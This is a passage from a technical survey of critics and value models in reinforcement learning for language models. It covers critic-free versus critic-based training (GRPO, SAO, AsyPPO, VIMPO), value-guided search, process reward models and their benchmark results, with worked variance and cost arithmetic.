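The critic can provide this benefit without ranking individual actions, as long as it can detect whether the task is still on course. This may be why critics help in agent training even though Liu, Kai and colleagues found that they rank early actions hardly better than chance.

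de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, found a similar effect of length outside language models. They tested GRPO and other critic-free baselines on standard control tasks, and all of them did worse than PPO except on short tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Smaller groups worked better than larger ones, which de Oliveira and colleagues connect to groups that mix unrelated episodes. A language model's group consists of answers to the same prompt, which makes its average a better baseline. Agents in these control tasks also usually start from scratch. The study therefore supports the effect of length but can't tell us how long a language task must be before a critic pays off.

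### One answer per prompt

Agent tasks vary greatly in how long they take, and a group average is available only when the slowest answer in the group has finished. If completion times follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of eight takes 2.7 times the average. *Asynchronous* training avoids idle hardware by letting the policy generate new answers while updates continue, but a group method must still hold finished answers until the group is complete, and they become more outdated as the policy changes.

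Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the wait by sampling one answer per prompt and using a critic as the baseline. Their method, SAO, also allows more prompts in each update. For $B$ answers with $n$ per prompt, the variance of the average update is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{B/n} + \frac{\text{variance within prompts}}{B}$$

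With 128 answers, one can cover 16 prompts in groups of eight, or 128 prompts with one answer each, which makes the first term eight times smaller. If answers are quick to generate, one can generate more of them. If each takes an hour of work in a software environment, the critic's more efficient use of answers matters much more. In some settings, such as learning from live users, a second answer to the same request may not be possible.

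When each prompt gets only one answer, training depends heavily on the critic. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large amount of data and update it twice for each policy update. During reinforcement learning they freeze its attention layers, which had produced unstable gradients. They use the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO with $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the final reward a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, so the observed reward remains a large part of every advantage.

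SAO also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. The table compares SAO with GRPO, with and without this token filter. All three methods trained the same 30-billion-parameter model, with a Python tool for mathematics and a programming environment for the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with token filter | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
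| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

On mathematics, the filter accounts for 65% to 80% of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO, which collapsed after about 160 updates. The remaining lead of about 4 points appeared only after roughly 400 updates. Both methods used 128 answers per update. Hou and colleagues averaged up to 16 evaluations of each trained model, but that doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

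They also tested a baseline that needs neither a critic nor a group, the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. The model trained with it scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, an average of past rewards worked at least as well as a critic, but the answers were far shorter than SAO's, which could reach 128,000 tokens. Past rewards for a prompt also come from older policies, which makes them less reliable when the policy improves quickly.

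Removing SAO's changes to critic training gave less consistent results. Training all the critic's layers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on AIME 2025 but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. Updating the critic once instead of twice lowered it by 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so we can't tell from single runs which change matters more.

### The same problems with and without a tool

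SAO's pretrained critic is not public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method with a critic that starts as a copy of the policy. They compared it with GRPO on mathematics problems, which a 4-billion-parameter model solved either in text alone or over several turns with a Python interpreter. They also tried a combined method, which trains the policy with group averages until the critic passes a test and then switches to single answers. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

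| Setting | Updates | GRPO | Critic, no pretraining | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 | 35.1% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Text only | 500 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Python tool | 100 | 51.4% | 45.4% | 52.2% |
| Python tool | 500 | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |

The critic began badly in both settings. When policy updates started, its explained variance was about −3 in the text setting and −5 with the tool, and it reached zero only around updates 30 and 36, respectively. By the end, the critic was slightly behind GRPO in text and slightly ahead with the tool, which fits the idea that tool results make progress easier to predict. But each difference amounts to less than two of the 90 test problems, and the two settings started from different trained models.

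In the text setting, the critic's run fell behind GRPO after about update 50, when explained variance was already positive. Each of the 128 answers in a batch came from a different prompt, so positive explained variance showed only that the critic was better than one average for the whole batch. That is a much weaker baseline than GRPO's average for each prompt, so the result does not necessarily contradict EVPO's rule.

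The combined method trains the critic on the reward minus the group's average, so knowing a prompt's difficulty no longer lowers the loss. It switches to sampling one answer per prompt once the critic's predictions account for enough of the remaining variation and usually rank correct answers above wrong ones. However, this test uses the critic's predictions at the last token, where predicting the reward is easiest.

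The combined method didn't switch to its critic until update 142 in the text setting and 137 with the tool, so at update 100 its policy was still learning from group averages, like GRPO's. Its 7.4-point lead over GRPO at that stage must come from something other than the critic, such as different rules for limiting large updates, or chance. That lead is larger than any of the final differences in the table, so the small differences between GRPO and the critic after 500 updates are weak evidence of which baseline is better.

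### Values for tokens or for turns

An agent's rollout alternates between the model's own text and replies from the environment. The policy doesn't choose the replies, so SAO leaves them out of the updates and connects the last token of one turn to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \hat V(\text{first token of the next turn}) - \hat V(\text{last token of this turn})$$

This spares the critic from predicting values in the middle of the environment's reply. Hou and colleagues say that it also filters out the environment's randomness, but the next turn's value already reflects the reply, so a lucky search result still raises the advantage of the token before it. Bai and colleagues derive the extra variance that such randomness adds.

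A *turn-level critic* instead assigns one value to each turn, so all the tokens in the turn share one advantage. Hou and colleagues compared two versions with a token-level critic. After 400 updates, training with the token-level critic gave scores of 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. The scores were 87.3% and 62.8% with a turn-level critic that used the prediction at the turn's last token, and 85.8% and 60.5% with one that averaged predictions over the turn. They attribute the difference to the finer training signal from individual tokens.

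Another possible explanation is that both turn-level versions calculate a turn's baseline after reading some or all of the turn. If a good tool call raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, the prediction at its last token is already close to 0.9. Subtracting that prediction removes most of the credit for the call. It also violates the condition that a baseline must not depend on the action. A fair test would use the value just before the turn begins.

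*SAPO* (2026) describes ArCHer and HiPER as methods that divide long tasks by separating planning from execution on different time scales. SAPO itself trains on single rollouts and uses one model for both the policy and its value estimates, so it doesn't need a separate critic.

### The cost of the critic

Comparisons with equal numbers of answers, such as the one by Qi and colleagues, leave out the computation needed to train the critic. For a network with $N$ parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations and training on it about $6N$, so GRPO needs about $8N$ per token. A critic of the same size that makes one prediction and two updates, as in SAO, adds $2N + 12N = 14N$, for a total of $22N$. By this rough estimate, GRPO could generate and train on 2.75 times as many answers with the same computation.

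For short mathematical answers, sampling additional answers might help more than a critic. For agents, the amount of computation matters less, because much of the time goes into generating long outputs one token at a time and waiting for tools.

A smaller critic also reduces the cost. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that a critic of 0.6 billion parameters could guide policies of up to 8 billion, though not as well as a critic of the policy's own size. Their method, AsyPPO, averages the predictions of two small critics. If both have the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error variance of

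$$\sigma_\delta^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging the critic with an error variance of 0.06 in the first table with a second critic would bring the variance below the boundary of 0.04 only if $\rho$ were below one third. Two critics that start from the same model and train on the same data make almost identical errors, and Liu and colleagues found that averaging them helped little. In AsyPPO, they therefore divide the answers to each prompt between the critics. This makes the critics' predictions differ more, but it requires several answers per prompt, which removes one of the main advantages of having a critic.

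On mathematics, AsyPPO improved on PPO by more than 6 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points for policies of 8 and 14 billion. It used 20% less peak memory and was about 20 seconds faster per update, or 2% to 3% of the total time. The full method also skips policy updates in states where the two critics agree most closely. In one experiment that trained several times on the same answers, this step alone added about 6 points, so better value estimates may explain only part of the improvement.

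Laboratories have used both approaches. Liu and colleagues mention that the Qwen models use GSPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO. Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This shows that a critic is practical at that scale. But their comparisons with GRPO used the 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 would have been worse with a group average.

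## What do value models built for guiding search learn?

Value models built for search can distinguish promising unfinished answers from unpromising ones well enough for the search to beat a majority vote among finished answers. They are worse at finding the step where an answer goes wrong, partly because a wrong step may hardly lower the chance of success. Because a search keeps the highest-scoring answers, it tends to select ones that the model scores too highly. Apart from early work on sentiment, toxicity and chatbots, the evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers.

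### From baseline to guide

The usual method is *beam search*. The policy writes several continuations of each unfinished answer, and each continuation may be a token, a reasoning step or a block of thousands of tokens. The value model scores the extended answers, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores. This repeats until the answers are complete. The search can then return the answer with the highest score or take a *weighted majority vote*, which adds up the scores of the answers that reach the same result and returns the result with the highest total.

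Search depends entirely on how a value model ranks alternatives, whereas PPO never uses a critic's ranking directly. A critic that predicts only how hard each prompt is makes a decent baseline, but it gives every continuation of a prompt the same score, so a search guided by it would choose at random. Adding 0.3 to every prediction of an exact value model would make it a poor baseline but wouldn't change the search's choices. PPO critics often rank steps hardly better than chance, so they probably wouldn't guide search well.

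### Reusing a PPO critic

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, nevertheless got good results from critics that PPO training would normally have discarded. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before choosing each token, it runs a number of simulations, 50 in the sentiment experiment. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at every state taking the token $a$ with the highest

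$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that token, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours tokens that have high probability under the policy but few visits. The critic estimates the value of each new state, and the search averages this value into the estimates for all earlier states on the path. After the last simulation, the method picks a token based on visit counts.

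One task was to continue a negative prompt with positive text of at most 20 tokens, using GPT-2 Large as the policy. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the desired sentiment.

| Method | Positive continuations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the PPO policy | 52.4% |
| Best of 50 by critic score | 51.5% |
| Best of 50 by reward-model score | 72.2% |
| Token-by-token choice by critic score, no tree | 62.5% |
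| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% |

The critic didn't help choose among finished texts, but it was the better guide during tree search. This may be because PPO doesn't train the critic to match the reward at the state after the last token, while the search mostly evaluates earlier states.

The comparison with ordinary sampling overstates what the critic contributes. With one simulation and one candidate token, the search reduces to taking the policy's most likely token every time, and that already gave 64.1%, though with almost no variety. Training the policy ten times as long gave 86.3% without any search, with some loss of fluency. Liu and colleagues estimate that a naive search takes 100 times as much computation as ordinary sampling in this experiment, a multiple equal to twice the number of simulations, before savings from reusing parts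 of the tree.

Tree search seems to help because it averages many of the critic's predictions and also uses the policy's own probabilities. On a chatbot task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89 when each token was chosen by the critic's score alone, but rose slightly from 1.72 to 1.75 with tree search. A critic that is too inaccurate to choose single tokens can therefore still help when a search combines its predictions over several steps.

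### Labels from sampled continuations

Researchers can also train a value model specifically to judge unfinished answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied method for doing this in mathematics. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured this by having a 7-billion-parameter model complete the solution eight times from that step. The step's *soft label* is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. The verifier trained on hard labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

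A hard label isn't a direct estimate of the value. If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, the label is 1 with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This probability is 0.08 for $p = 0.01$, 0.57 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.94 for $p = 0.3$. A model trained on such labels learns to separate dead ends from everything else but can hardly distinguish a fair chance of success from a very good one. *Math-Shepherd* also compared the hard labels with human judgments of 160 steps. With four completions, 86% of the labels were right, but accuracy fell with more completions because a lucky success after a wrong step became more likely.

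The verifier ranked finished solutions by their lowest step score. With 256 solutions per problem, it beat a majority vote for every generator. It improved accuracy for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 5.1 points on GSM8K (93.3% against 88.2%) and 1.6 points on a 500-problem sample of MATH (47.0% against 45.4%). For Llama 2 70B, the gains were 5.2 and 5.1 points respectively. The verifiers had 70 billion parameters for GSM8K and 34 billion for MATH, so running them added substantial computation.

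### Token-level values for long reasoning

Sampling eight completions from every step is impractical for long chains of thought, which may contain hundreds of line breaks and no clear steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids step labels. For each of about 45,000 problems, models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote 14 answers. A fixed 1.5-billion-parameter policy then completed each answer once from each of four random points, which gave 2.5 million examples after filtering. A 1.5-billion-parameter value model learned to predict whether the completion would be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. The predicted probability of "correct" serves as the value.

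Every token in a completion has the final outcome as its label, as in training an ordinary critic at $\lambda = 1$. The main differences are that the policy stays fixed, the dataset is large and varied, and the loss is cross-entropy instead of squared error.

The search compares blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps half the candidates each round. Answers stop at 16,384 tokens, so the search runs for at most four rounds, and it ends with a weighted vote. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 2024 and 2025.

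| Policy and number of answers | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no search | Search with weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 256 answers | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| 7B, 128 answers | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| 14B, 64 answers | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

For the smallest policy, 3.5 of the 6 points come from weighting finished answers and 2.5 from choosing among unfinished ones. Choosing blocks at random, with the same weighted vote at the end, was less accurate than choosing them by value, so the predictions about unfinished answers contain useful information.

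The search's lead over majority voting is smallest with the 14B policy, where it scored 7.4 points below majority voting on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger policy's reasoning differs too much from the 1.5B completions that the value model learned from. But the number of answers also fell as the policies grew, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

These comparisons hold the amount of generated text equal, but not the computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds only 0.024% to the computation of the 1.5B policy, but they count only one token per score. A separate network has to read the whole block before it can score the end of it. By the same arithmetic, a 1.5B value model needs as much computation to read 16,384 tokens as a 1.5B policy needs to write them. The overhead is therefore about 100% for the 1.5B policy, 21% for the 7B one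 and 11% for the 14B one. Reading still takes much less time than writing, because the network processes all the tokens in parallel.

The value model may have learned, in part, to predict whether an answer will finish within the length limit. Up to half of the 1.5B policy's answers hit that limit, which counts as failure, and the search shortened the average answer from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Predicting which answers will run too long is useful, but it doesn't require finding mistakes.

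On AIME 2024, blocks smaller than 4,096 tokens gave worse results. Chances of success differ more after a long block than after a single step, so a model can rank long blocks correctly even if it cannot rank single steps. Wang and colleagues did not compare their model's predictions with the success rates of repeated continuations, so it is unknown whether the model ranks single steps better than a PPO critic does.

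### A wrong step with a high value

The value after a step depends on the policy that continues from there, but the step's correctness doesn't, so a wrong step can have a high value and a correct step can have a low one.

Suppose a policy writes that 17 × 6 = 112. It notices the error 90% of the time and then solves the problem in 90% of those cases. If it always fails when it misses the error, the value after the wrong step is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that eight completions all fail is less than one in 500,000, so Math-Shepherd's method would label the step as good. Suppose instead that the policy makes a correct first step on a problem that it can finish only 5% of the time. The chance that all eight completions fail is $0.95^8 = 0.66$, so the same method would usually label this correct step as bad.

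This ambiguity makes single examples hard to interpret. In one competition problem from Wang and colleagues, an answer started from a misreading of the expression in the question and never corrected it, yet the value model gave it 0.337. They take the score as a sign that errors are hard to detect in coherent text. But the score would also be accurate if the policy corrected the misreading and solved the problem in about a third of its attempts. Only repeated completions could show which explanation is right.

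Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well models trained on such labels find errors. They compared hard Monte Carlo labels with judgments by a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same 860,000 samples, and with a smaller set of human judgments. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on wrong and correct solutions. The last column shows how often the model chose a correct solution out of eight, averaged over seven benchmarks.

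| Training labels | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 samples | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, 860,000 samples | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judges, 264,000 samples | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo labels were the best of the three on easy GSM8K problems and by far the worst on the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. There, the model trained on them accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. This is as expected from the example with the correct first step, since many correct steps on hard problems still lead to failure.

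The order reverses when the task is to choose a correct answer, but the differences are at most a point, and a majority vote did better than all three, with 66.2%. The setup also put the Monte Carlo model at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which makes sense if each score is the chance that a step is correct. Values already take the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them penalizes a solution whose outcome was uncertain at an earlier step. When they used only the last step's score, the models with Monte Carlo labels did clearly better.

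The experiment shows that value labels are a poor way to train an error finder, but they may still be useful for guiding a search, where a repairable mistake shouldn't count for much. Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of label by keeping only the samples on which the completions and the judge agreed about where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the F1 score was no lower than with the judge's labels alone. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with this filter reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points at choosing among eight answers. Wang and colleagues later used this model to guide the long reasoning of their 1.5B policy, which then scored 40.2%, barely above the 39.7% from majority voting. The gain may have been small because the 7B model had trained on much shorter solutions. A strict error finder may also penalize false starts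 that a reasoning model later corrects.

### Progress under a different policy

A few months before that work on labels, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that step correctness is the wrong target, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover a solution. They proposed rewarding *progress*, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. This change is the step's advantage.

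A value combines the quality of the latest step with the promise of everything before it. Suppose a search has two unfinished answers. A new step lowers the first answer's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while a new step in the second raises its chance from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that uses value alone ranks the first answer higher, even though its latest step did harm. If the search adds progress, the change in value from the latest step, with equal weight, the scores become 0.50 and 0.60, and the second answer ranks higher. If the values were exact and there were no further choices to make, this would be a mistake, because the first answer would still be more likely to succeed. The argument for including progress is that it keeps the search from committing too early to one approach.

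Setlur and colleagues also measure progress under a separate policy, the *prover*. The score for a step is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the base policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ is a weight. If the prover were the base policy itself, reinforcement learning would gain nothing. Since $Q^\pi = V^\pi + A^\pi$, and $V^\pi$ acts as a baseline with no effect on the average, what remains is $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$, the ordinary update with a larger step size.

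A prover that is too strong succeeds from almost any prefix, and one that is too weak fails from almost any, so a step hardly changes either prover's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues found that a prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best one is a good choice. If it can check answers perfectly, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the base policy's probability of success. The table shows how much two steps change this prover's chance of success.

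| Change in the base policy's chance | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| From 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

A moderate $K$ gives more credit for progress where the base policy usually fails. It can't change the ranking of steps taken from the same state, because the prover's chance of success rises whenever the base policy's does. Math-Shepherd's hard labels are samples of the prover's chance of success with $K = 8$, but its verifier predicts that chance instead of the change in it.

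A different kind of prover can change the order and also bring progress closer to correctness. In the arithmetic example, the base policy's chance of success falls only from about 0.9 to 0.81 after the wrong product, while the chance for a prover that never rechecks its work falls from about 0.9 to zero. This may help explain why Setlur and colleagues found that a prover can improve a base policy stronger than itself.

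They call a model trained to predict the prover's progress a *process advantage verifier*. With Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, they report that beam search with these verifiers was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished answers with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more efficient. That comparison changes both the scoring and whether search is used, but they also report that adding progress works better than using values alone. Wang and colleagues object that a step that helps the prover may not help the policy. For example, if the prover can finish an algebraic proof but the policy can't, rewarding the prover's progress leads the policy into a proof it will fail to complete.

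### When a search exploits the model's errors

A search that keeps the highest-scoring continuation favors continuations that the value model overestimates, as well as good ones. If 100 continuations are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.25 too high on average. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this effect to 1993 work on Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method.

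Overrating a candidate is harmless when all the candidates are equal, but harmful when most of them are dead ends. Suppose one continuation has a value of 0.5, fifteen have a value of zero, and the value model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. A dead end then scores highest about 25% of the time, compared with 4% if there were only one dead end. After four such choices, a search that keeps only the top candidate would still have a viable answer about 32% of the time.

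*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses this failure mathematically. The risk depends on how large the score gap between viable and hopeless prefixes is relative to the noise in the scores, and it grows when a weak policy proposes mostly hopeless prefixes. Keeping more candidates reduces the risk, because several hopeless prefixes must then outrank every viable one, but doesn't eliminate it. A value model therefore can't fully make up for a weak policy, even though search would be most useful there.

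Several experiments fit this account. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, accuracy rose with the number of candidates when the verifier had 70 billion parameters but fell when it had 7 billion. A small verifier also made a large policy's results worse than a plain majority vote. Wang and colleagues found that search helped only when they used the weighted vote, which limits the influence of one overrated answer, and not when they returned the single answer with the highest score. Outside mathematics, *From r to Q* (2024) describes a similar pattern for beam search with a PPO-trained summarization model. Two beams improved the summaries, while five or seven made them worse and much longer.

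*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves with constructed examples that even exact values can mislead a search. In a simpler case with graded rewards, one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.6, and another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its value is 0.5. A search that keeps only one prefix chooses the first and ends with 0.6. If it had kept the second, it could have compared continuations at the next step and probably ended with 1. The values don't account for this because they predict how well the policy does when it continues without a search.

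One way to limit the harm from a value model's errors, without correcting them, is to make the search's choices reversible. Ordinary beam search can't return to a prefix it has dropped because of a noisy score. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps earlier prefixes in a pool and chooses the best candidates within random subsets of it, so an overrated prefix can crowd out only those in its own subset. The paper reports higher accuracy on mathematics problems than strong searches without backtracking, for the same number of generated tokens.

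## Does the policy already contain its own value estimate?

A language model's activations contain a fairly good estimate of how likely the model is to solve a given prompt, and a small linear probe can read it out. The probe that researchers have used in training predicts only this overall chance, not how individual steps affect it. Researchers can also derive a value for every prefix algebraically from the policy's token probabilities, but this value is exact only if the policy is already optimal. Much of the evidence again comes from mathematics, though the probe experiments also cover code, tool use and other tasks with automatic checks.

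### Values from log-probabilities

When training includes a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$ and measured against a frozen reference model, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward after choosing token $a$, minus the penalties still to come, if the policy continues optimally. $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the optimal value of the state is $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. The next state is certain, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Taking logarithms then gives

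$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the token's advantage. *From r to Q* derived this identity for language models in 2024, building on similar results in other areas of reinforcement learning. With a single reward at the end, adding up the terms from the prompt to position $t$ gives the value of any prefix:

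$$V^*(s_t) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{k<t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

If we know the value of the prompt, two models' token probabilities are enough to compute all the other values, without a critic.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal value depends only on $p$, the reference model's chance of success from that state:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

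If $\beta = 0.1$ and a token raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the optimal value rises only from 0.93 to 0.99, because the optimal policy nearly always succeeds from either state. But the optimal policy is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times as likely as the reference model to write this token. The ratio of a perfectly trained policy's token probabilities to the reference model's would therefore show how much each token helped the reference model.

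*From r to Q* uses the identity to reinterpret direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model, by increasing the preferred answer's total log-ratio relative to the other's. The prompt's value is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. Although people judge only whole answers, the total log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the trained model assigns credit to each token.

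The evidence that this credit is sensible is an example from a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model. In a summary of a post about a job interview, the researchers changed an offer of \$38,000 to \$250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios stood out at both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but both errors contradict the post directly, so the example doesn't test whether log-ratios can identify a step that makes a later failure more likely.

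### When the policy is not optimal

The identity produces numbers that look like advantages for any pair of models. *From r to Q* proves that every language model is optimal for some reward function, but that function need not be the one used in training. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every token appears to have no effect. Later, the log-ratios show which tokens training has made more likely. If noisy updates have reinforced a mistake, the mistake gets a positive advantage.

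Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, try to make the implied values correct by training the policy to satisfy the identity. Their version leaves the KL penalties out of the value, which adds a term to the identity. The advantage of a token becomes

$$\hat A_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\text{KL}(s_t)$$

where $\text{KL}(s_t)$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. It equals the policy's average log-ratio in that state, so the advantages average zero, as they should.

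After the last token there is no more reward to come, so the final value must be zero. Kang and colleagues use this as an anchor. They estimate the value of the prompt by the average reward $\bar R$ of eight answers and add a loss that is zero when the implied values end where they should:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t - (R - \bar R)\right]^2$$

The advantages should add up to $1 - \bar R$ in a correct answer and to $-\bar R$ in a wrong one. A second, PPO-style loss uses the token advantages $\hat A_t$ to update the policy.

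It is worth checking which of the two losses supplies the token-level credit. Kang and colleagues hold the KL term fixed when they differentiate $L_V$, so the update from this loss is

$$\beta\left[(R - \bar R) - \sum_t \hat A_t\right]\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor in brackets is the same for every token in the answer. At the start of training it equals $R - \bar R$, the advantage in Dr. GRPO. At first, the value loss therefore works like a critic-free method with one score per answer. Differences between tokens come only from the second loss, which contains no reward and strengthens the changes the policy has already made relative to the reference model.

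The implied values also seem to stay far from the anchor. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.0005$. If three of eight answers are correct, the advantages in a correct answer should add up to 0.625, which requires a total log-ratio of at least 1,250. In a 1,000-token answer, tokens would on average have to be about 3.5 times as likely as under the reference model. This is impossible for any token that the reference model gives a probability above 0.29, and fluent text contains many such tokens. A total log-ratio of 50 would move the implied value by only 0.025 between the prompt and the end of the answer, making the implied value function almost as flat as the critics it is meant to replace. The second loss can still use the relative sizes of the advantages, because the method rescales them in each batch.

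### VIMPO's results

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and compared VIMPO with GRPO. In another pair of runs they flipped 25% of the rewards at random. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 18.0% |
| GRPO | 79.6% | 19.3% | 17.6% | 33.2% |
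| VIMPO | 81.6% | 21.7% | 20.8% | 34.0% |
| GRPO, 25% of rewards flipped | 75.2% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 28.9% |
| VIMPO, 25% of rewards flipped | 78.2% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 32.3% |

VIMPO scored higher on every test, but each result comes from a single training run. Kang and colleagues also tuned VIMPO's two extra coefficients and kept the shared settings the same for both methods. The lead of 3.2 points on AIME 2025 equals about one problem out of 30.

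The VIMPO paper suggests that VIMPO tolerates noise better because its token advantages don't depend directly on each reward. The table isn't enough to tell whether this is right, since the runs with flipped rewards stopped after 200 updates and the others trained to the end. VIMPO also learned faster, so it would probably be ahead at update 200 for that reason alone.

Removing the second loss slowed learning, so the loss contributes something, though not necessarily accurate credit, because the full method also moved much farther from the reference model. For a direct check, Kang and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect answer to a counting problem and sampled 32 continuations from each of ten prefixes. The implied advantages and the measured changes followed a broadly similar pattern, and the advantages were low where the wrong answer began to overcount. But the comparison covers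 only one problem, and it rescaled both curves to the same range, which hides any difference in size.

VIMPO avoids keeping a critic in memory, but it needs a reference model, which many GRPO programs have dropped, and it computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every token. Kang and colleagues did not compare it with PPO.

The identity describes an optimal policy, so it doesn't explain why ordinary training without a critic makes progress. The value-gradient hypothesis, from May 2026, is a separate attempt to explain that.

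### A probe on the policy's hidden states

A more direct approach is to look for the value in the activations that the policy computes anyway. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, do this with a method called POISE. Their probe is a linear regression with three kinds of input:

- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt, taken from one middle layer
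- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the policy's reasoning, from the same layer
- the average entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, computed separately for the whole answer, the reasoning and the final result

For Qwen3-4B this makes 5,123 numbers, so the probe has about 5,000 weights instead of a critic's 4 billion.

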